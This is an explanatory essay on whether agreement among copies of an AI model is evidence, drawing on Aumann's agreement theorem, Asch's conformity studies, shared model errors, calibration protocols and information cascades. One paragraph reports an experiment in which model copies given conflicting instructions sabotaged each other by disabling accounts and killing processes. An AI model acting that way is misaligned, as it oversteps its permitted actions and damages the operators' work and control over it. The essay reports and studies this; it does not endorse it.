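# Should identical copies of an AI agree? Rational convergence and social deference

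## What copies of a model share, and where they can differ

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Chatbots run on such models, and so do AI agents, which use tools and work through long tasks with little supervision. The company that operates a model runs many copies of it at once, each in a separate session. If two of these copies give the same answer to the same question, should the person who asked count their answers as two separate opinions?

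The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. On that view, two sessions are two entities, each with what Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs. But the two may still have only one piece of evidence between them, like two witnesses repeating the same rumour. How much a second copy's answer adds depends on what differed between the copies and on whether one of them saw the other's answer first.

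The question has become practical because laboratories now put many copies to work on one task. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in 11 days by dozens of agents running its model Claude. A group of about 10,000 agents solved a famous problem about fluid flow the same month, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A computer can check a finished proof whether or not the agents agree about it, but most work has no such checker, so it is tempting to rely on agreement among the copies instead.

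### Weights, context and sampling

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds to any input. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats over an enormous amount of writing. The company then loads the same weights into every copy, and nothing a copy reads during a session changes them.

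The context is everything a copy has received or written so far in its session, including instructions, the question, documents, tool output and its own earlier reasoning. The model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), written *p*(next token | context). The weights determine the function *p*. The software then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At a high temperature, unlikely tokens come up more often, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token.

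Two copies with the same weights can therefore differ only through their contexts or through chance. Their contexts can differ in information or in instructions, which, along with chance, makes three sources of difference.

Copies of a model can differ in the information they have. Suppose one copy has read a crash report and another has seen only the program's code. If a manager asks both whether the program is ready for release, they may reasonably disagree, as two doctors might if only one had seen the patient's blood test.

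Copies with exactly the same information can still reason differently, because each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next. An early token may start one copy on an algebraic argument and another on a numerical check, and the two can reach very different conclusions. Neither knows a fact about the world that the other lacks, though one may have noticed a step that the other missed. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all of this variation. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o with identical prompts at temperature zero still disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions.

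The last source of difference between copies is their roles and instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, this one difference in instructions was enough to cause conflict. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work, for instance by disabling accounts and killing competing processes. The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, but in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 it ended by force or was never settled. In its mathematical work, OpenAI deliberately varied the instructions, giving some groups of agents versions of the problem that called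 for a proof and others versions that called for a disproof.

When none of these differences is large, copies behave very similarly. Anthropic started 30 agents on one model at the same moment and asked them to build a game, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing exercise that left the subject open, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". The range of possible names and titles is practically unlimited, so matches like these between strangers would suggest copying, but copies of one model can match independently because their shared weights make the same name probable for all of them.

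### How far shared weights resemble a shared prior

A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives to a claim before taking some evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For a claim H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Priors matter here because Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners with the same prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Two people never quite meet these conditions. As Scott Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement*, a common prior requires them to give the same probabilities even to the possible readings of an ambiguous sentence and the possible ways of weighing evidence. Copies of a model seem to come much closer because, given the same context, they have the same probabilities for every next token, and so the same habits of reading and weighing evidence.

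The copies' weights are exactly the same, so they respond alike to the same text. But the theorem requires a prior, which must also be consistent across different texts. Suppose a model gives a film a 20% chance of scoring at least 95 with the critics and, in another session, a 15% chance of scoring at least 90. These answers can't come from a single probability distribution, because every film that scores at least 95 also scores at least 90. Two copies might therefore disagree merely because their users worded the question differently.

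Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested for this kind of incoherence. They built sets of logically related questions from forecasting questions and asked the model each one in a separate chat. Then they looked for a Dutch book, a set of bets at the model's stated odds that loses money whatever happens. For example, someone who puts 60% on one outcome and 50% on the only alternative would pay 1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays out 1. A Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities break the basic laws of probability. The answers from separate chats often did not fit any single probability distribution.

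Another test is whether a model's predictions drift as it imagines further data. A coherent reasoner cannot expect imagined data to make it more confident, because any reason to expect higher confidence later is already a reason for higher confidence now. Statisticians call this the martingale property. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violate it on several simple tasks and concluded that the models are not Bayesian in general.

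However, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow the theorem more closely when they receive new evidence. Filbry and colleagues also saw large gains once models could reason at length and run code. On problems with a known correct posterior, modern reasoning models computed it exactly. But the experimenters supplied the prior in those problems, so the result shows only that a model can update well from a given prior. It doesn't show that all copies of a model bring one coherent prior of their own to an open question. That needs to be tested for each model and each kind of question.

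Sampling also makes copies of a model less like ideal reasoners. An ideal reasoner with a given prior and evidence has one posterior and reports it. A model that assigns 70% probability to "yes" and answers immediately will say "yes" in about seven sessions out of ten and "no" in the others. Two copies can therefore contradict each other even when the probabilities behind their answers are identical.

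### Pooling evidence, social deference and shared error

Agreement can arise in several ways that look the same from outside. Three friends waiting at a station each say the train leaves at 6:10.

Perhaps two of them remembered 6:00, but the third has just read the departure board and told them what it said. They changed their minds because a board is better evidence than a memory. This is pooling evidence, which means changing one's view by as much as the information behind another's view warrants. Their agreement is trustworthy, although it still depends on a single reading of the board.

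In another case, the friend who read the board saw 6:00. The other two said 6:10, and although she knew they were guessing, she gave their answer instead of her own. Social deference means moving toward others' answers by more than the information behind them warrants, and here it hid the only good evidence the group had.

The three friends may also not have influenced each other at all, but each looked up the train at home in the same out-of-date timetable. The weights can have the same effect on copies of a model. A shared error is a mistake that copies all make because they have the same weights. A passer-by who hears "6:10" three times cannot tell which of these things happened without learning what each friend had seen and who spoke first.

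Copies of a language model often make the same mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had three copies of a model work out something hidden about a teammate, such as which signalling convention the teammate followed in the card game Hanabi. A single copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, compared with 11% for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. If the copies erred independently, all three would misread the same teammate in 3.4% of cases with the first model and 0.15% with the second. The actual figures were 16% and 9%. Dividing these by the single-copy error rates shows that when one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong about half the time for GPT-5.4-mini and about four times in five for Claude Opus 5.5.

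Some of this overlap does not come from shared weights, because an ambiguous situation misleads almost any observer. Beaumaster and Schrater found a milder version of the pattern in people. Comparing copies of one model with copies of different models shows roughly how much shared weights add. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for Fermi estimation, the rough guessing of quantities that nobody has at hand. Different models shared many of their errors, and copies of the same model shared clearly more. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of between 0.73 and 0.91, compared with between 0.37 and 0.60 for answers from different models, where 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall in perfect step.

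### Conformity in people

Psychologists studied deference in people long before anyone could run copies of an AI model, and researchers on language models have borrowed their vocabulary and experiments.

The best-known experiments on conformity are psychologist Solomon Asch's, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Groups of seven to nine male students matched the length of a line to one of three others, a task on which people err less than 1% of the time without pressure. All but one student in each group were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of 18 rounds they unanimously gave the same wrong answer aloud. The 123 real subjects went along with 36.8% of these wrong answers, though about a quarter of them never did. With one ally who answered correctly, subjects erred a fourth as often. A single opponent had little effect, three opponents produced errors 31.8% of the time,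 and adding more, up to 15, made little further difference. If subjects had treated each additional opponent as independent evidence about the lines, the pressure should have kept growing. Many subjects suspected that the others were just following the first speaker, but yielded anyway. Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions* reports that later repetitions found some decline in conformity in North America since the 1950s and some variation across cultures, but considerable conformity everywhere.

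Asch's subjects yielded for different reasons. Some told him "I am wrong, they are right", and others wanted to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, called these motives informational and normative influence. Informational influence leads people to accept what others say as evidence about reality, while normative influence leads them to meet others' expectations, whatever they believe to be true. They repeated Asch's task with 101 students in several social settings. Over 24 rounds with a wrong majority, subjects who sat face to face with the others made 7.08 errors on average, and those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.92. When students behind the same partitions heard that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, the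 average rose to 12.47, and about half of them mentioned a sense of obligation to the group. Subjects who wrote down their own answers on a signed sheet before seeing the others', and then answered behind the partitions, averaged only 1.38 errors.

The errors that subjects made behind the partitions matter most for the comparison with machines. Asch's subjects averaged less than one error when alone, so considerable influence remained after most of the social pressure was gone. Deutsch and Gerard took this influence to be informational. They remarked that a person might change an answer in much the same way after reading a measuring instrument, when there is no one to please. According to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, a real change of opinion, whereas people who conform to fit in may keep their earlier beliefs.

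In related work on groupthink in the 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis proposed that close-knit groups tend to seek agreement so strongly that they stop examining their plans critically, according to The Psychologist. He studied American policy failures such as the unpreparedness at Pearl Harbor, the Bay of Pigs landing and the escalation of the Vietnam War. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, he found that the participants had not considered the full range of alternatives and had rejected outside opinion unless it supported them. Because Janis chose cases that had ended badly, they illustrate the pattern well but cannot show how often close-knit groups decide badly. He also put much of the blame on loyalty, and copies that meet for the first time in a shared task have no common past to be loyal to.

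Deutsch and Gerard distinguish informational from normative influence by motive, whereas pooling and deference, the terms used earlier for the friends at the station, differ in how much weight someone gives to others' answers. A copy may treat its peers' answers purely as evidence, with nothing resembling a wish to fit in, and still defer because it gives that evidence too much weight. That weight is easier to measure in a machine than motive is.

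*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) measured social conformity in nine language models. Each model received one private clue, such as a patient's symptom, and the opinions of one to three advisers, and the prompt stated how reliable every source was. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule would give each source a weight of 1. When sources were right 67% or 70% of the time, the models gave both their own clue and the advisers weights below 1. When sources were right only 55% of the time, the weight on the advisers rose above 1.55, while the weight on the private clue was 0.81. The paper calls this last result "normative-like". Decision weights cannot reveal a desire for approval, but these do show deference, because at 55% reliability the models moved toward the advisers more than that reliability justified.

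## Two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior

Judging whether a copy has moved too far toward its peers requires knowing how far an ideal reasoner would have moved. Economists and computer scientists have studied this question for reasoners who share a prior since the 1970s, beginning with Robert Aumann's theorem.

### What Aumann proved

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Having the same prior means both start with the same probability for every possible state of the world. Both must also update by Bayes' rule on whatever they learn. Common knowledge means each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The two may have entirely different evidence, and neither has to know the other's.

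Common knowledge is a stronger condition than it looks. Aumann gave a small abstract example that fits two copies looking for a bug in a program. The bug is equally likely to be in any of four modules, numbered 1 to 4. Modules 1 and 4 handle payments, and the copies want the probability that the bug is in one of those two. Copy A has read a log that shows whether the bug is in the first two modules or the last two. Copy B has tested module 4. The bug is actually in module 1, so A has narrowed it down to modules 1 and 2 and gives a probability of 1/2. B's test passed, which leaves modules 1, 2 and 3, so B gives 1/3.

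Each copy can work out the other's number before hearing it. A knows that B's test passed, and B knows that A would give 1/2 whichever half the log pointed to. They still disagree because their numbers are not common knowledge. As far as B can tell, the bug might be in module 3. In that case A's log would point to modules 3 and 4, and A would think that B's test might have failed, making B certain of a payment bug. B therefore doesn't know whether A knows B's number.

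Aumann's proof describes each reasoner's information as a partition, a division of the possible states into groups. The reasoner learns only which group contains the true state. A's groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and B's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. What is common knowledge depends on a set S, which starts with the true state and grows by adding every state that either reasoner cannot tell apart from one already in S, until there are none left to add. Starting from module 1, A's groups add module 2, B's add module 3, and A's then add module 4. S therefore contains all four modules, so the copies have no common knowledge about where the bug is.

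S always consists of whole groups from A's partition, and equally of whole groups from B's. Suppose it is common knowledge that A's posterior for a claim H is *a*. Then A must have the posterior *a* in every one of its groups G inside S, which means that

P(H and G) = *a* × P(G).

Adding up these equations for all of A's groups in S gives

P(H and S) = *a* × P(S).

If B's posterior *b* is also common knowledge, adding over B's groups in the same way gives P(H and S) = *b* × P(S), so *a* = *b*. In the example, B's posterior is 1/3 in one group and 1 in the other, so it is not common knowledge and the proof does not apply.

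### Reaching agreement by exchanging probabilities

Reasoners who start out disagreeing can reach common knowledge by talking. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) model two reasoners who take turns announcing their current probabilities. Each updates on what the other's announcement reveals, but they never exchange the evidence itself. If each reasoner's partition has finitely many groups, the two always end up with the same posterior.

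The copies hunting for the bug reach agreement quickly. A announces 1/2, which B expected, so B learns nothing and announces 1/3. This reveals that B's test passed, which A already knew, so A repeats 1/2. This time B learns something, because if the bug had been in module 3, A would have just learned that it was not in module 4 and would have announced 0. B therefore rules out module 3 and moves to 1/2. The two now agree, and they would have reached the same answer by combining the log and the test result.

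Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, explains why such an exchange must end. Whenever the listener learns something from an announcement, one of the listener's groups of states splits into smaller groups. Ideal reasoners never forget, so these groups never merge again, and a finite number of states allows only a finite number of splits. Once no one learns anything from further announcements, the posteriors are common knowledge and, by the theorem, equal.

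B moved all the way to A's number because B could infer what A must have seen in order to repeat it. In bargaining, each side would instead give some ground. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis built examples in which both reasoners repeat the same conflicting numbers for as many rounds as one likes and then suddenly agree, because each repetition rules out some possibilities about what the reasoners have seen.

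Four decades later, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that almost any finite series of announcements could come from two ideal reasoners with a common prior. The only exceptions are series in which one reasoner announces 0 or 1 and the other does not immediately agree. In one of their examples, both reasoners say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. In another, one reasoner says 3/4 throughout, while the other says 1/4 twice and then 3/4. An overseer who reads only the numbers that two copies exchanged therefore cannot tell whether a copy that changed its answer was pooling evidence or deferring. The overseer also has to know what each copy had seen and what it might have seen instead.

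In an example from *The Complexity of Agreement*, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice, having heard this, says 90%. If the two are ideal reasoners with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, not the 10% or 15% most people would guess, though it might turn out to be 85% or 95%. Her 90% already takes his 5% into account, and by the martingale property she cannot expect his remaining evidence to pull it down. So she should be unable to predict whether his next estimate will be above or below hers. Human arguments rarely go like this. As Hanson points out in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, people can often predict that someone's estimate will still be above or below their own, even after they announce that prediction. If, over many exchanges, copies regularly stop short of the number they have just heard, or regularly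 overshoot it, they are not exchanging information as ideal reasoners would.

How long does agreement take? A proof that the exchange ends would be of little use if it took a million years. *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two reasoners will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1 / (δε²)

messages. To agree within 0.1 in 90% of cases, for instance, they need at most 1,000. Remarkably, the bound does not depend on how much each of them knows, so it is the same for copies that have read one page each as for copies that have read a thousand. The reason is that as long as the two often differ by more than ε, every message raises the average square of their estimates by more than δε². This average rises as the reasoners become better informed and their estimates spread out toward 0 and 1, but it can never exceed 1. The reasoners don't even have to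 send exact numbers. A similar bound holds if they only say "high", "low" or "medium", relative to the estimate of an imaginary listener who has heard the whole conversation but has no evidence of his own.

Working out what to say is much harder. Each reasoner has to consider what the other would have announced in every state that is still possible, including the other's reasoning about the first. The paper gives a procedure that approximates this by random sampling, and the number of steps does not grow with the amount each reasoner knows. But even for very rough agreement, with ε and δ both at 1/2, it takes more than 2^36864 basic steps. No computer could carry out that many, so no language model could use this method, even though the conversation itself can be short. Aaronson expected better procedures to reduce this number.

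The bound also holds only relative to the reasoners' shared prior, which determines the probability 1 − δ. Aaronson notes that if this prior does not match the world, it is hard to prove anything.

### What two announcements of 0.7 warrant

Suppose two copies assign a prior of 1/2 to a claim, and each gets one clue that is right 70% of the time. Both clues suggest the claim is true, so each copy announces a probability of 0.7. What should they believe after hearing each other?

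The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The copies start with odds of 1, and a clue in favour multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If the copies have separate clues in favour, with independent errors, they should multiply by 7/3 twice. The odds become 49/9, which is a probability of 49/58, or about 0.845. If both copies saw the same clue, they should multiply only once and stay at 0.7, since neither has evidence the other lacks. If they have separate clues that point opposite ways, one copy announces 0.7 and the other 0.3. The factors 7/3 and 3/7 cancel, and both copies should return to 0.5.

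A copy often will not know where its peer's number came from. Suppose it thinks the two are equally likely to have shared a clue or seen separate ones. Separate clues point the same way only 58% of the time, while a shared clue always leads both copies to the same number, so hearing the same number raises the probability of a shared clue from 50% to about 63%. The copy should then move its estimate to about 0.753.

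| Announcements | Where the clues came from | What both should then believe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | two separate clues | 0.845 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | one clue that both saw | 0.7 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | unknown, with even chances beforehand | 0.753 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | two separate clues | 0.5 |

The same report from a peer can therefore justify different conclusions, depending on the evidence behind it. A copy that moves from 0.7 to 0.845 because a peer who read the same document also reports 0.7 is counting one clue twice. If a copy has a clue against the claim but switches from 0.3 to a peer's 0.7, it is ignoring its own clue. Both mistakes are cases of social deference. A copy makes the opposite mistake if it stays at 0.7 after a peer with a separate clue also reports 0.7.

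Aumann raised a related difficulty, which is that a person's stated probability does not reveal how much evidence is behind it. In his example, a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. One person has tossed it four times and got three heads, and so gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads. Another has got one head in four tosses and gives 1/3. Together they have four heads and four tails, so both should move to 1/2. But the first person would also have said 2/3 after a single toss that landed heads. The two would then have two heads and three tails between them, and both should move to 3/7.

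Ideal reasoners can overcome this because their common prior covers how many tosses each might have had, and they can keep exchanging revised numbers until they agree. Real copies would find it much easier to say "2/3, from one toss" at the start. Announcing only "yes" or "no" would lose even more information and could start a cascade, in which later copies follow earlier ones, so their answers no longer reveal their own clues.

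### Agreement without accuracy

Two agents each toss a fair coin, see only their own result, and state the probability that the coins match. An agent that sees heads knows that the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so it says 1/2, and it would say the same if it saw tails. The other agent reasons the same way. Their posteriors are therefore equal and common knowledge from the start, and the agents would learn nothing by repeating them. But if either agent said how its coin landed, the other would know whether the coins match.

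In ordinary work, one copy might read a contract and another the invoices to check whether a supplier charged the agreed prices. Neither document looks suspicious alone, so if the copies tell their manager only how worried they are, they may agree that there is no particular reason for concern and miss an overcharge.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, in almost all cases, a single exchange of posteriors is enough to reach the answer that the reasoners would get by pooling their evidence directly. Suppose, for example, that the second coin instead lands heads 51% of the time. The agent with the first coin now reports 0.51 if it sees heads and 0.49 if it sees tails, so the other agent can tell which it saw. The exchange can fail only when different observations lead to exactly the same number, which is unusual. However, this result depends on exact reporting. If the agent rounds both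 0.51 and 0.49 to "about even", its report no longer reveals what it saw, so the result is less reassuring for copies that talk in words or round figures.

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) shows that agreement between two reasoners does imply accuracy if their clues are substitutes, meaning that each clue is worth less to someone who already has the other. An estimate is accurate in this sense if it is close to the one the reasoners would make with all their information combined.

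They measure the worth of a clue by how much it reduces the expected squared error of the best estimate. Let Y be the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Write Y₀ for the best estimate with neither clue, Y_A and Y_B for the best estimates with one clue, and Y_AB for the best estimate with both. A's clue is a substitute for B's if

E[(Y − Y_B)²] − E[(Y − Y_AB)²] ≤ E[(Y − Y₀)²] − E[(Y − Y_A)²].

The left side is the value of A's clue to someone who already has B's, and the right side is its value to someone who has neither. In the example with two separate clues, the expected squared error without any clue is 0.25. The first clue reduces it by 0.04 and the second by a further 0.029, so the clues are substitutes. In the coin example, seeing one coin doesn't reduce the error, but then seeing the other reduces it by the full 0.25, so the clues are complements. The full condition, called rectangle substitutes,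 requires the inequality to hold no matter what earlier messages have ruled out about A's and B's clues.

If the condition holds, any conversation that brings the reasoners to agreement also brings them close to the pooled estimate. Specifically, if a quarter of the average squared gap between their estimates is at most ε, then the average squared distance of each from the pooled estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3). This guarantee is weak unless the reasoners agree very closely. If their estimates typically differ by 0.002, it ensures only that each is typically within about 0.3 of the pooled estimate, though they may well be much closer. Frongillo and colleagues prove similar results for other measures of distance, including one that treats chances of one in a hundred and one in ten billion as very far apart. That measure suits questions about rare disasters, because squared error would barely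 distinguish those two chances.

The theorem averages over all the clues the copies might have received, so matching once does not count as agreement. If two copies with separate clues both announce 0.7, they have not yet reached the pooled answer of 0.845, and before hearing each other they would have given opposite answers 42% of the time. They agree in the theorem's sense only after each has updated on the other's announcement, because they then match whatever the clues were.

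Even full accuracy in this sense only means drawing the best conclusions from the available evidence given the common prior. If that prior is badly wrong, two copies can pool their evidence perfectly and still make the same error.

### Whether copies have a common prior

Critics of Aumann's theorem have mostly attacked its assumption of a common prior. The economist John Harsanyi defended that assumption, arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities, so any differences must come from different information. Aumann admitted that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly, but he thought this was inconclusive evidence against a common prior, because each may suspect the other of systematic errors in calculating a posterior.

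*The Complexity of Agreement* ends by arguing against the common prior. Aaronson had expected the length of the conversation or the amount of computation to be a fundamental obstacle to agreement. After finding that neither was, he concluded that it was a mistake to treat people as "initially-identical Bayesian 'containers'" that different experiences later fill. He remarked that a child who goes to Sunday school is not updating a prior over all possible religions. But the container description is almost literally true of copies of a model, which start with the same weights and then fill up with different contexts.

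In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson offers a more general argument for common priors, starting from the fact that every prior has an origin. If you learned that your firm belief that fleas sing came from an experiment on your brain, you would presumably want to give it up. To reason about such cases, Hanson imagines each person before anyone knows who will get which prior. At that point the person has a pre-prior, which gives probabilities both to events in the world and to the ways priors might be distributed among people.

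Hanson then requires each person's pre-prior and prior to fit together. For person *i*, with pre-prior *q*ᵢ and prior *p*ᵢ, and for any event E,

*q*ᵢ(E | *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ) = *p*ᵢ(E).

If you start from your pre-prior and then learn what priors everyone received, you should end up with the prior you actually have. This result doesn't depend on anyone else's prior, so once you know your own, you must treat the others as providing no further information about the world.

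In Hanson's example, two astronomers have the same data but different priors, so they disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Each must believe that their own prior would have been different only if the relevant facts had been likelier to be different, and that the other's prior has no such connection to the truth. Neither can believe that their priors could just as easily have been swapped. But if the priors came from genes, a swap would have been just as likely, because inheritance does not depend on the size of the universe. People who agree enough about where their priors came from must therefore have the same prior.

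Copies of a model all got their weights from the same training run, so no copy can claim that its own weights are more reliable. But the argument does apply to the instructions they receive. If an operator randomly tells one copy to be an optimist and another to be a sceptic, these roles may help them look for different considerations, but they are no more evidence about the question than a gene for optimism would be. By Hanson's standard, the copies should not let the roles affect their final probabilities.

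*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay on Hanson's argument, questions that standard. It discusses an example from Wei Dai in which a programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two thirds of the time or one third. The robot can keep this belief without breaking any law of probability, and Hanson's condition does not tell it how to find a better one. The essay agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's position, but asks why a rule about pre-priors should apply to an agent that doesn't have one. The example also shows that a common origin does not guarantee accuracy, since two copies of the robot would have the same prior and agree about every coin while both being wrong.

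A common prior is nonetheless worth a great deal when reasoners try to reach agreement. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studied the same kind of exchange without one. For two agents and one task, the bound on the number of messages becomes proportional to

D + 1 / (ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states of the task. With 30 yes-or-no facts, D is already about a billion, whereas Aaronson's bound for reasoners with a common prior does not depend on D at all.

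Copies get this benefit only if their weights give them a prior. Filbry and colleagues found incoherence in answers from separate chats, which undermines the step in Aumann's proof that adds up the groups in S. The two reasoners get the same sum only if each one's probabilities for the parts add up to its probability for the whole, and both give the whole the same probability.

Suppose two copies have the same evidence about a bridge. One, asked whether it will fail, gives a probability of 0.4, and the other, asked whether it will hold, gives 0.5. If they try to follow Aumann's reasoning, each will take the other's number as a sign of evidence it lacks and will update on it, though that evidence does not exist. One critic, Konigsberg, holds that Aumann's theorem does not apply to language models.

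### Requirements weaker than perfect reasoning

Agreement may not require perfect Bayesian reasoning, though. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a form of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events to which it assigns a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. It doesn't need a prior to be calibrated, and we can check its calibration from its record.

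Their main example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can notice things that aren't in the data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day, they consider a new case. The model gives a probability, the doctor replies with another, and they take turns until their probabilities are within ε of each other. Then they learn the outcome and go on to the next case. The doctor could equally be a second copy of the model with access to different records.

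The requirement, which they call conversation calibration, is that each side's forecasts be right on average given both its own latest number and the number it has just heard. Take all the days on which the doctor said 0.4 and the model then replied 0.6. The event should have happened on 60% of them. In symbols, for every round *k* and every pair of values *v* and *v′*,

Σ (*p* − *y*) = 0,

where *p* is the model's forecast and *y* is the outcome. The sum covers the days on which the model said *v* in round *k* just after the doctor had said *v′*. The same must hold for the doctor's replies. An ideal reasoner with a correct prior would meet this requirement, but would also be right on average given the entire conversation so far. Collina and colleagues ask only about the last two numbers, which makes the condition much easier to satisfy.

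Suppose each side's replies are calibrated given both the number it just heard and the number it replies with. Then, over a long enough series of days, the two sides come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. Aaronson found the same bound for perfect reasoners. When one side hears 0.4 and replies 0.6, calibration means that the average squared error of its reply is lower than that of the number it heard by (0.6 − 0.4)², or 0.04. Every reply that differs from the previous number by more than ε likewise reduces the average squared error by more than ε². Since the error cannot fall below zero, long disagreements must be rare, and those that occur make the final forecast more accurate.

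Collina and colleagues also give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that approximately meets the requirement, whoever it talks to. The method starts with the model's own forecast and uses past errors to correct later ones. In a further version, the two sides say only which action they recommend, such as a treatment or a test, and they agree in at most 1/(εδ) rounds. With more than two parties, it is enough for one party to be calibrated with respect to each of the others, and each of the others with respect to that one.

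Conversation calibration can expose some kinds of deference without access to a copy's reasoning. If two copies have read the same 70% clue and both move to 0.845, the event will still happen only 70% of the time, a gap that becomes visible over many cases. If a copy drops its own contrary clue and adopts a peer's 0.7, the event will happen in only half of those cases. The test requires many comparable questions with known outcomes, so it cannot settle whether a particular agreement was sound. It also misses evidence that the copies never put into their numbers. For example, suppose two agents each see a different fair coin and are asked for the probability that the coins match. If both always say 1/2, they are perfectly calibrated and agree immediately, but they never find out whether the coins match.

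## Copies given different clues

Copies of a model have the most to gain from one another when each has read something the others have not. If five copies search five different sets of records, their combined findings may settle a question that none could settle alone. But copies often exchange only their answers, which may not reveal the findings behind them. Economists showed in 1992 that a group sharing information this way can reach the wrong conclusion even if everyone in it reasons perfectly.

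### Cascades among careful reasoners

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better, and each has a private clue of the same quality. Ninety-nine of the clues favour B, but the person with the only clue for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer the first person's clue. Her own clue favours B, so the two cancel out, and she goes to A because of the initial 51%. She would have gone there whatever her clue was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same is true of everyone after him, so all 100 end up at A, although the clues together make it practically certain that B is better.

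Nobody in the queue has made a mistake. The second person weighs her clue correctly, but by joining the first she hides it from everyone behind her. Banerjee calls this harm to the others the herd externality. If she had followed only her own clue, the third person would have seen one choice for each restaurant and used his own clue to choose B, and the rest would have followed him.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often such a cascade ends in the wrong answer in a simple case. Their model fits a line of copies that check, one after another, whether a program has a fault. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each copy has its own clue, which is right two times in three. Each copy sees the earlier answers but not the clues behind them, and tosses a coin if the evidence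 balances exactly.

The first copy follows its clue and, suppose, answers "faulty". If the second copy's clue also indicates a fault, it gives the same answer. If not, the two clues cancel and it tosses the coin. Suppose the third copy sees two answers of "faulty". The first doubles the odds of a fault, since the clue behind it is twice as likely if the fault is real. The second is weaker evidence because it may have come from the coin. The second copy would answer "faulty" with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 if there is a fault, and 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 if there is none, so its answer multiplies the odds by only 5/4, bringing them to 5/2. If the third copy's own clue indicates no fault, the odds halve to 5/4, which is still a 56% probability of a fault. The third copy should therefore answer "faulty" whatever its clue is. The fourth copy learns nothing from the third's answer, so it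 should also answer "faulty", as should every copy after it.

The first two answers are both right with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9 and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they differ and cancel, and the third copy starts afresh as if it were the first. So 5 cascades in 7 settle on the right answer and 2 in 7 on the wrong one. For clues that are right with probability *p*, the share of cascades that end up right is

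*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

A single copy that trusted its own clue would be wrong one time in three. The thousandth copy in the line does only slightly better, and is wrong two times in seven. If just 101 copies answered without seeing one another's answers, their majority vote would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. Better clues help, but even when they are right 90% of the time, about 6% of cascades go wrong. Cascades also start quickly. However poor the clues, the chance that no cascade has started after ten answers is below one in a thousand.

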